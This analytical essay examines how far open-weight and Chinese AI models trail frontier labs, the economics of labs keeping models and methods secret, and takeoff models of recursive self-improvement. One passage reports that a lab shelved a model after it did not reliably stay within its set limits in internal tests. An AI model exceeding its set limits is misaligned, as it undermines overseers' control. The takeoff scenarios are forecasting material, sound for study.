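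The lag is shorter in the latest count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests that Chinese models could soon trail by up to nine months as tighter export controls and defences against distillation take effect. It cites an index from Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

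A follower can be only a few months behind and still score well below the leader. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an earlier version of the same index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months before. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. A big jump by the leader doesn't change the lag at first. If a follower then takes nine months to match the jump, the lag will grow to nine months, but nobody will know that until the follower has matched it.

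### The lag in hacking skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap only for cyberattack skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests in which each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Each model also had ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

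GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap.

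AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Later tests suggest that matching them takes time. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to the news site The Decoder. The model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed the hardest levels of a test of writing working exploits. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed models by six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their results don't show that the lag has grown.

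### How long a leader stays on top

The leading closed labs are much closer to one another. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 more times, and the median leading model had stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at a little over three months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

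These figures count every change in the leading model, even when both models come from the same company. In Epoch's list, o1 follows o1-mini and o3-pro follows o3, and all four are OpenAI models. Many of the changes may also have been near ties. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves less than 2 points in seven weeks, while Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model is often about 10 points wide. Some of that uncertainty affects neighbouring models alike, so the order is more reliable than the width suggests, but a model can still lead for seven weeks by a very small margin. The turnover is good evidence that no company had moved out of its rivals' reach by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how quickly one company could copy another's discovery.

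### Why following is cheaper

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet such companies stayed within several months of the frontier, which would be hard to explain if catching up cost as much as leading.

Followers can catch up quickly partly because they know the goal is reachable. In 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes with great accuracy, but at first described its design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute in training. The team could commit to one broad approach because it knew that approach worked.

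A follower can also skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader, which could save a lot because experiments take up most of a lab's research compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training, though, so the saving is far from complete. Waiting also helps a follower because newer chips do more work per dollar and researchers publish useful methods in the meantime.

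Hints from the leader shorten the search further. Epoch's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement in September 2024. Anthropic's first reasoning model for customers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. If the rumour is true, most of the five months between the announcement and the release went into turning the method into a product.

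These advantages have limits. A new training run might take three months, during which the leader moves on. Leaders also copy followers, which is especially easy when the follower publishes its model. Epoch guesses in its essay that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that this and the other savings together make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The savings also mainly help a follower narrow the gap. To get ahead, it needs discoveries of its own or more compute.

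### DeepSeek's answer to o1

OpenAI announced o1-preview, the first version of o1 on sale, on 12 September 2024. It kept the details of the method private but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which has a model try many solutions and strengthens whatever led to the good ones. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, it released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and a paper explaining the method, a little over four months after o1-preview and about six weeks after the full version of o1.

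DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model it had released in December. In an experiment called R1-Zero, V3 attempted maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and training rewarded correct attempts. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model's success rate on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, rose from about 16% to 71%. Its chains of reasoning grew longer during training, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

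To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in four steps. It trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Next, it collected about 800,000 good answers, most of them from the improved model, and trained on those. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's own comparison. On a set of graduate-level science questions it scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. It did less well on the unusual machine-learning problems in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but not one that fully caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go further and claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable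 work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they seem right to contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider good enough for many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

In its V3 report, DeepSeek said training took 2.79 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use, which it valued at $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 an hour. In a version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, it put the additional reasoning training at $294,000. The total is just under $6 million.

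The total leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent to be able to build R1. The V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and neither figure includes salaries or chip purchases. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. The figures also exclude anything R1 may have gained from American models. American agencies allege that DeepSeek deliberately distilled those models. DeepSeek said in *Nature* that it had not intentionally trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used contained many of them.

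Epoch estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training o1, but it calls its o1 figure a speculative guess and says many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. The estimate also covers only the training of the two finished models. It leaves out failed attempts, including those OpenAI made when it had to find out whether this kind of training worked.

### How fast the cost of a past result falls

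Estimates of how much less money or compute it takes to match an earlier result vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. The table compares the R1 figures with prices from AISI's hacking tests and the fall in training compute since GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues reported. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the 30-fold figure for R1.

| Earlier model | Later match | Time between | Times cheaper | What the cost covers |
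|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 months from o1-preview | 10 | Compute for training (rough estimate) |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 months from o1-preview | 30 | Use of the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 2.5 | Each hacking task that both models solve reliably |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | 45 | Each hacking task that both models solve reliably |
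| GPT-2 | A model using 2026 methods | 7 years | 700 | Compute for training |

AISI's two comparisons cover similar periods and the same kind of task, yet one saving is 18 times the other. Much of that difference probably comes from model size and each company's pricing, which includes a profit margin or sometimes a loss. Training compute is a better guide to technical progress. The GPT-2 figure works out to about 2.5-fold a year, the low end of the 2.5-fold to tenfold estimates of yearly progress in algorithms.

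How far behind a follower appears also depends on the test. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, they needed several times less compute to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, but at least hundreds of times less on a standard set of maths problems. Matching a model at one skill takes much less compute than matching it at everything it does.

These rates of algorithmic progress can't by themselves explain why the measured lags are so short. With a tenth of the leader's training compute, a follower relying only on better algorithms would need about a year to match a past result at the high estimate of progress, and two and a half years at the low one. Open-weight models have taken four to seven months, so followers must also be catching up in other ways, such as distillation and access to more chips.

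### Why the true gap may be larger

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test Epoch built from photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, which few labs are likely to have trained for. Second, Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and leading labs do not always release their best models.

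The second problem affects any comparison by outsiders. If a leader uses each model privately for three months before selling it, a follower that matches the public model after four months would be seven months behind. But followers also have unreleased models, so the error in the publicly measured gap is the difference between the two delays. According to Globaia, METR assessed Anthropic's progress from inside the company in November and found a faster trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR counted newer unreleased models.

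Old tests also hide gaps. According to Epoch AI, the best models tend to score close to the maximum on a test of AI ability within one to three years. If the leader has 98% and the follower 96%, the test can't show how much harder a problem the leader could solve. Epoch's index reduces this effect by combining many tests of different difficulty, but it needs a steady supply of new tests, and followers may have few published results on those.

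### How to tell if a leader is escaping

A leader whose own progress speeds up its research can pull far ahead in capability while its followers stay the same number of months behind, as with two isolated economies. A better test than a lengthening lag is how the lag changes when the frontier speeds up.

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind, which is about seven months at 14 points a year. The frontier then triples its speed to 42 points a year. If the cause is something every lab can use, such as better published methods, the follower speeds up too, so the gap stays at 8 points and the lag shrinks to a little over two months. If the cause is the leader's own AI and nothing leaks, the follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the point where the leader sped up. The lag stays at seven months and the gap grows to 24 points. A steady lag during a sharp acceleration would therefore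 be evidence that the leader was pulling away, although the followers might appear to be keeping pace.

The evidence would be strongest if it came from private tests, included unreleased models and compared labs with similar amounts of compute. If their compute differed, a chip shortage at Chinese companies could be mistaken for the effect of self-improvement at an American one. According to Epoch's essay, the two causes should combine in the next few years, because companies with the most compute can run more copies of the best AI on their own research. A long lead would not settle the question either, since GPT-4 led for a year before its rivals caught up.

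Epoch's index of public models has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, so it shows no acceleration to test. METR's assessment suggests that progress may have begun to accelerate inside Anthropic, and METR considers the risk of even faster progress significant. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't yet compare any speed-up with how far behind the followers are.

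## What does a lab gain and lose by keeping its best models secret?

Hoarding means keeping discoveries or models inside a project instead of publishing or selling them, and Anthropic's redactions are one example. Most leading labs hoard their training methods but sell the resulting models. A lab can also hoard a model by letting only its own staff use it. Either choice can lengthen a lead, but a lab that loses little revenue by hiding its methods may lose a great deal by hiding a model.

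### What a secret is worth

Suppose a lab finds a trick that makes its research 10% faster. If it publishes the trick, its rivals speed up too and nobody gains on anybody. If it hoards the trick, it moves 10% faster than a rival until the rival finds the same trick or the secret leaks. Say the rival would need *D* months on average to find it alone, a leak would take *L* months on average, and neither becomes more likely as time passes. The secret then lasts, on average:

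*D* × *L* / (*D* + *L*)

If *D* and *L* are both 12 months, the advantage lasts six months, because either event ends it. At 10%, that adds up to about 18 days of extra progress. The table shows what happens if better security doubles the time a leak takes.

| Time the rival would need to find it alone | Secret lasts, if a leak takes 12 months | Secret lasts, if a leak takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
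| 3 months | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 36 months | 9 months | 14.4 months |

Security keeps a secret for more than five extra months if rivals would take three years to find it, but for only about an extra week if they would take three months. Hoarding is therefore much more valuable if progress depends on a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky expected, than if it comes from many small ones that rivals will soon find or replace.

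A lab can gain a large lead by keeping many small tricks secret. Suppose it finds one trick a month, and each makes its research 10% faster. If a rival would take 12 months on average to find a trick independently, and leaks also take 12 months on average, each secret lasts about six months. The lab then has about six private tricks at any time, which together make it 1.77 times as fast as a rival with no secrets of its own. Now suppose AI doubles the pace of research everywhere, so the lab finds two tricks a month and the rival would find each one in six months. If leaks still take 12 months, each secret lasts four months, so the lab has eight at a time and is 2.14 times as fast. If leaks also speed up, to six months, each secret lasts three months, so the lab still has six and its lead is unchanged.

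Nobody has measured how long an AI lab's secrets last, but two reports from October 2026 were discouraging for the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* reported that security testers had used flaws in other firms' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service where the company does much of its work.

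Firms in older industries also rely more on secrecy than on patents. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing in 1994 and found that firms in most industries relied most on secrecy and on being first, and least on patents. Later surveys of American firms have found much the same preference for secrecy. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out that a patent, unlike a secret, still protects an invention when two firms make the same discovery. But a patent reveals the method and usually takes years to obtain, which makes it a poor fit for a lab whose lead is a few months. It would also be hard to enforce against a rival that used the method in private.

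### What a closed lab gives up

The largest cost of keeping a model secret is lost sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on the year before, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). A lab that sold nothing would have to raise that money from investors, who would have only its promises to judge it by. A lab can reduce the loss by selling its second-best model, at least while that model is as good as anything its rivals sell. Secrecy therefore costs a lab more when a rival is close behind.

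Investors also want to know what they are paying for, but telling them doesn't always help the lab. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reported that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of an event at which the company disclosed financial details. Share prices were falling around the world at the time, so the disclosure may not have been the main cause.

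Listing on the stock market makes it harder for a lab to keep its progress secret. Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and in August it said it had not reached that threshold. It has since reported in its filing for a stock-market listing that it has, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

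A lab that keeps its best models secret also loses its customers' help in finding faults and new uses. This matters less for research, because the lab's own researchers are demanding users. One such researcher told METR that a habit of trying ten ideas on Claude at once had led to promising directions. But a lab that wanted its AI to run factories or hospitals would learn little from its own programmers, so secrecy does more harm to a project aiming at the output threshold than to one aiming at the research threshold.

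Secrecy can make it harder for a lab to recruit researchers who want to publish. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that publishing builds a researcher's reputation, and that this probably matters most to the best young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. The leading labs have since become much more secretive and still recruit well, presumably because shares in a company worth a trillion dollars make up for publishing less. This disadvantage should shrink further as AI systems, which don't need to build careers, do more of the research.

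When several labs keep their research secret, they duplicate one another's work, as Bostrom notes. He also points out that an innovator loses less by sharing an idea than it might seem. Copying takes time, so the innovator has a short monopoly even on an idea it gives away, and it may own something that the idea makes more valuable. His example is a mining company that finds a way to reach ore in its own ground and profits even if other mining companies use the same technique. Similarly, a lab with many more chips than its rivals can benefit from a method that works best at large scale, even if those rivals use it too.

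Bostrom concluded that a lab choosing to be more open about its basic research would probably speed up AI progress a little. He was less sure about the effect of forcing every lab to be open, because that might also reduce research spending.

### Why labs held models back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Rodriguez reports that Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same skill, so there was a strong safety case for restricting access. But the restriction also left rivals with fewer accounts through which they could distil the model, and it did not limit Anthropic's own use of it.

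The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The decision is easier to attribute to safety because it delayed sales while OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. But the delay was short, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted.

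On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a mathematics model that it kept private. Mathematicians could check the proofs, and investors and recruits could see what OpenAI was capable of. Rivals learned that such results were possible, but they could not query the model. The manuscripts gave them very little to train on compared with the 150,000 exchanges in the smallest distillation campaign Anthropic reported. OpenAI got much of the publicity of a product launch with little risk of copying. This suggests a commercial motive for keeping the model private, though an untested model may also be unsafe to sell.

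Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and the model topped a public index before people could use it. Zvi attributed this to bad marketing, which suggests that some delays aren't strategic.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company redacted METR's report because revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that faster rivals would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. Anthropic had both a commercial and a safety reason to redact the report, so we can't tell from the redaction which one decided it.

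Anthropic's call in June for the world to have the option of pausing AI development raised the same doubt. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but judged that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. A lab's actions are better evidence of its motives when it gives something up for safety, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts for more than the redactions.

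Bostrom explains why a leader with good intentions might still want secrecy. If everyone has the same algorithms, more projects will be close to the front. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished. A leader that is only two months ahead can't do that work without losing its lead, possibly to a less careful project. It also can't accept a safe system that runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. A longer lead solves both problems, but only if the leader is willing to use it for safety. Bostrom also accepts that openness makes it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

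### How long models stay inside

Outsiders see little of this work, though in September several labs described how far they had automated their own research. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research under human supervision. A month later, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) covered a report that gave "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were pursuing self-improving AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will be automated almost entirely out of public view.

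METR's investigation is the best source on how long finished models stay private. It identified three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months their training ended. The table adds GPT-4, whose date OpenAI disclosed.

| Model | Training ended | Public release | Time inside the lab |
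|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Model 2 | July 2026 | Not by 5 November | At least 3 to 4 months |
| Model 3 | August to September 2026 | Not by 5 November | At least 1 to 3 months |
| Model 4 | September to October 2026 | Not by 5 November | Up to 2 months so far |

Three to five months is a reasonable estimate of the wait before release for a leading Anthropic model in 2026. If Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was Model 2, its wait was in that range. The estimate is rough, since staff may start using a model before its training ends or some time after. Some models never come out, and METR listed one from 2022 that Anthropic has not released.

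If a lab waits longer and longer to release its models, it appears to improve more slowly than it does. For example, if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grew from one month to four over a year, the public would see only nine months of progress in those 12 months, and would underestimate the lab's speed by a quarter. A constant delay wouldn't have this effect, because every public result would arrive late by the same amount.

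Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic. The company had estimated from its released models that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025. METR included the newer internal models and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks the internal models rule out the argument that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, which someone who looked only at public models could still make. Toby Ord objects, as Rodriguez reports, that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. METR in effect replied with evidence that nobody outside can check, since it had found the redacted material more persuasive than the test scores.

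The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests. If it was catching up, a doubling of its pace is weak evidence that it is pulling ahead of them.

The delay has a larger effect on comparisons with followers. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on Epoch's index. Three months of private progress adds 3.5 points to that gap at the public frontier's pace of 14 points a year, or 7 points at twice that pace. For a follower that releases its models as soon as they are ready, the true gap would be about 12 to 15 points. The leader's staff may also get more out of the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much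 compute with their own models as the public does.

Labs could make their progress easier to compare without revealing their methods. In November OpenAI published figures on how its models had improved over time at predicting text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It asked other labs to do the same and proposed the measure as a way of pacing the industry, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported. Such figures would show rivals how fast a lab was progressing, and perhaps how much they needed to hurry.

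### Two closed labs with the same secrets

Secrecy gives a lab no advantage over a rival that has already made the same discovery. Suppose two equal labs each find one trick a month and keep it from everyone else for six months, and that half of their tricks are the same. Each lab then has six secret tricks, three of which the other also has. The two labs are equally fast, and each is 1.77 times as fast as a follower that has none of these tricks.

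If the two labs pooled their tricks, each would have nine and would be a third faster. But if only one shared, it would still have six while the other had nine and pulled ahead. Each lab therefore has a reason to stay closed, although both would be better off sharing with each other and excluding everyone else. This secrecy slows both leaders but helps them stay ahead of the followers, so it could produce a takeoff limited to two or three projects instead of one.

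The result is different if the labs are not the same size. In a model that Bostrom calls too simple to be realistic, building an advanced AI requires several key ideas, and a closed group has to find all of them itself. If a small team has a 20% chance of finding any given idea within some period, a team ten times the size has an 89% chance. When only one idea is missing, the large team is about four and a half times as likely to succeed. When five are missing, its chance is 57% and the small team's is 0.03%, a ratio of about 1,800.

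In an open field, by contrast, everyone shares the earlier ideas and the winner adds the last one, so a team's chance of winning grows roughly in proportion to its size. The model leaves out leaks, which help small teams most. Without leaks, a small follower loses far more than a large one when the leading labs stop publishing.

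## How large a lead do the models say is enough?

A project with a lead of a few months can either reach far more capable AI while its followers are still working with earlier systems, or stop for a while and still be ahead. Li Gan, the economist whose model of an agreed pause came up earlier, covers both cases with one equation. The equation also includes copying, which Bostrom left out of his example of a six-month lead.

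### A follower that researches and copies

Gan scores capability from 0 to 1, using a scale that he defines in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). A score of 0 is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. A score of 1 is an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff period is the time the leader needs to get from 0 to 1. With the growth rates he chose, the follower's progress each month is:

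*a* × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*C* + *δ* × (*L* − *C*)

Here *L* is the leader's score, *C* is the follower's, and *t* is the number of months since the leader reached 0. The first term is the speed of the follower's own research. It starts from a small constant, *a*, and doubles every year, because compute doubles every six months in the model and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. The speed also rises with the follower's capability, so research with an AI at 1 is ten times as fast as with an AI at 0.

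The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the gap between its score and the leader's (10.6% in the main version of the model). If the follower overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to copy and the term is zero.

The follower starts six months behind, at a score of about −0.058. In the first month it gains about 0.0014 from its own research and 0.0062 from copying, so 81% of its initial progress comes from copying. Its own research is as slow as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute.

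If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its lag, because each month there is less left to copy. For example, in a simpler version where neither compute nor research productivity grows, suppose the gap is 6 points and the follower had been gaining 1 point a month, which is a lag of six months. About 0.8 of each point came from copying and 0.2 from its own research.

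| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Monthly gain from copying | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

In this version the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δ* × *G* / *a*) / *δ*, where *G* is the gap when the leader stops. The follower needs its own research to catch up fully. If it only copied, it would get closer but never draw level, because it would always be closing a share of the remaining gap.

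A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. This is less than its six-month lag because the leader made the same progress with the fewer chips it had at the time. A follower with half the leader's compute, which is what the leader had six months earlier, would need exactly six months. If a follower matched the leader's compute and also copied at the usual rate, the equation gives a little under four months.

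A leader that slows down is much safer than one that stops. In Gan's main version, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it spends about 0.86% of its compute on research. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. A follower that overtakes may still not finish first. In one example, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower secretly continues and passes it. Because of the wait, the leader has 64 times as much compute when it restarts, and it reaches the finish level of 1 before the follower, in month 39.6.

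### Where the inputs come from

Gan presents his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do. He took the main ones from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group judged that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability. It thought China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It gave 18 months for the takeoff period "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed.

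Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from copying, so Gan derived the 81% from these judgements, as the share that would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time. The share is sensitive to the lag. In the simpler version, with a 12-month catch-up time, it is 94% for a lag of four months, 80% for six, and 58% for eight.

The lag is the better-supported input because it fits the four to seven months measured for open-weight models. The catch-up time is much harder to check because a leader would have to stop for months before anyone could see how fast a follower closed the gap.

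Gan's model may also give the follower too little compute. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute while Chinese labs are close behind in the intelligence of their models. That pattern suggests that copying matters a great deal, but it could also occur with a stronger follower than Gan's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at ten to one. With a tenth of the compute, the follower would have about 32% of the leader's research speed at the same capability, compared with 13% in Gan's model. One reason to use a figure below 32% is that a country's compute is usually split between several labs.

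The table shows how the catch-up time changes with the follower's compute and copying. All the followers start six months behind.

| Follower | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| Main version, with copying at half the rate | 14.9 |
| Main version, with its own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Main version: 13% of the leader's research speed, 81% of initial progress from copying | 12.0 |
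| 27% of the leader's research speed, 61% from copying | 9.1 |
| 42% of the leader's research speed, 41% from copying | 7.6 |
| Half the leader's compute, no copying | 6.0 |
| All the leader's compute, no copying | 4.4 |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall between the fourth and fifth rows, at about eight and a half months. If that ratio is a better guide than 1.7%, the leader has about three and a half months less to spare than in the main version.

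These figures apply at the start of the takeoff. The takeoff's length doesn't affect them, because Gan sets the catch-up time to 12 months whether the takeoff lasts 18 months or 36. The length does affect how far ahead the leader is when the takeoff ends.

### What a few months are worth at the finish

On Gan's 18-month path, the leader takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only about three more to reach 1. Progress speeds up because research capacity keeps growing with compute and the AI doing the research becomes up to ten times as productive. A follower that is three months behind on the same path and copies nothing is therefore at about 0.5 when the leader reaches 1.

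The next table uses Gan's formula for the leader's path to compare takeoffs of different lengths. The last column gives the lead that leaves a follower at 0.5 when the leader finishes. The 0.5 level is only a convenient yardstick, since the model doesn't imply that an opponent at that level is defenceless.

| Length of takeoff | Compute | Score of a follower 3 months behind | Score of a follower 6 months behind | Lead that leaves the follower at 0.5 |
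|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Doubles every 6 months | 0.34 | 0.12 | 1.8 months |
| 18 months | Doubles every 6 months | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2.9 months |
| 36 months | Doubles every 6 months | 0.58 | 0.40 | 4.1 months |
| 36 months | Stays the same | 0.76 | 0.60 | 8.6 months |
| 10 years | Stays the same | 0.91 | 0.84 | 29 months |

Doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months raises the required lead by only about five weeks if compute keeps doubling. The last half of the scale then always goes quickly, because each extra year of takeoff doubles the leader's research capacity for that stretch. The lead has to be much longer if compute stops growing. On a ten-year path with fixed compute, a follower six months behind has almost caught up by the end, and keeping it at 0.5 would take a lead of nearly two and a half years.

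Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model gives medians between 9 and 18 months for the same stretch, depending on whose assumptions it uses. The 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the people who supplied the 18-month figure give some weight to takeoffs several times as long.

Copying helps the follower less than one might expect from the 81% figure. If neither side slows down, solving Gan's equation puts his main follower at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1. A follower that copied nothing and repeated the leader's path six months later would be at 0.29. The difference is small because copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month, while the leader covers half the scale in three months. With the same starting gap and the same research of its own, the follower would finish at about 0.22 if it copied at half the rate and 0.51 if it copied at twice the rate.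 A follower with as much compute as the leader and no copying would do best, reaching 0.61 and ending only about two months behind.

At the same compute, a leader at 1 does research more than four times as fast as a follower at 0.36. The follower also has far less compute of its own, so it can realistically keep up only by copying faster.

The follower might copy faster or slower than the equation assumes. The equation holds *δ* constant, but better AI would help the follower copy and so raise *δ* late in the takeoff. The equation also has a follower learn more the further behind it falls, whereas Bostrom thought a distant follower might learn less. At a gap of 0.6 on this scale, the effect Bostrom described might well be the stronger one, in which case a real follower would finish below 0.36.

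### Two months in the fastest scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario from the same forecasting group, has a faster takeoff. Its leading American company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and an AI vastly better than any human researcher by November. A supplement estimates that AI research runs at about 5 times its normal speed at the first milestone and 250 times at the second. China steals one of the company's models in February 2027, and by October the leading Chinese project is about two months behind.

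Even at this speed, a two-month lead does not give the leader an easy victory. In one ending of the scenario the company races on, and in the other it slows down to make its AI safer. In both, the American and Chinese AIs reach a deal. The follower is weaker but still strong enough to be worth bargaining with.

A six-month lag would have been much more serious. In November the follower would be where the leader was in May, when research was running at between 5 and 25 times normal speed. By then the leader would be doing research at least ten times as fast as the follower. People chose plausible numbers for each step of the story, so it is evidence of what they consider possible, but only weak evidence of how likely it is. In August 2026 members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the Automated Coder, so most no longer expected the scenario to run on its original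 schedule.

### How many years of progress fit into one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how far AI could advance through better software alone, once AI systems have taken over AI research and while the supply of chips stays the same. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ran a simulation many times, varying how much the AI researchers speed up progress at first, whether returns to research hold up, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They guess there is about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at the recent rate, in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

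Their model doesn't include a follower, but it gives a sense of how much a lead would matter. If three years of progress took exactly one year at a steady pace, a six-month lead over an isolated follower would equal 18 months of progress at the recent rate. If ten years of progress took one year, the same lead would equal five years.

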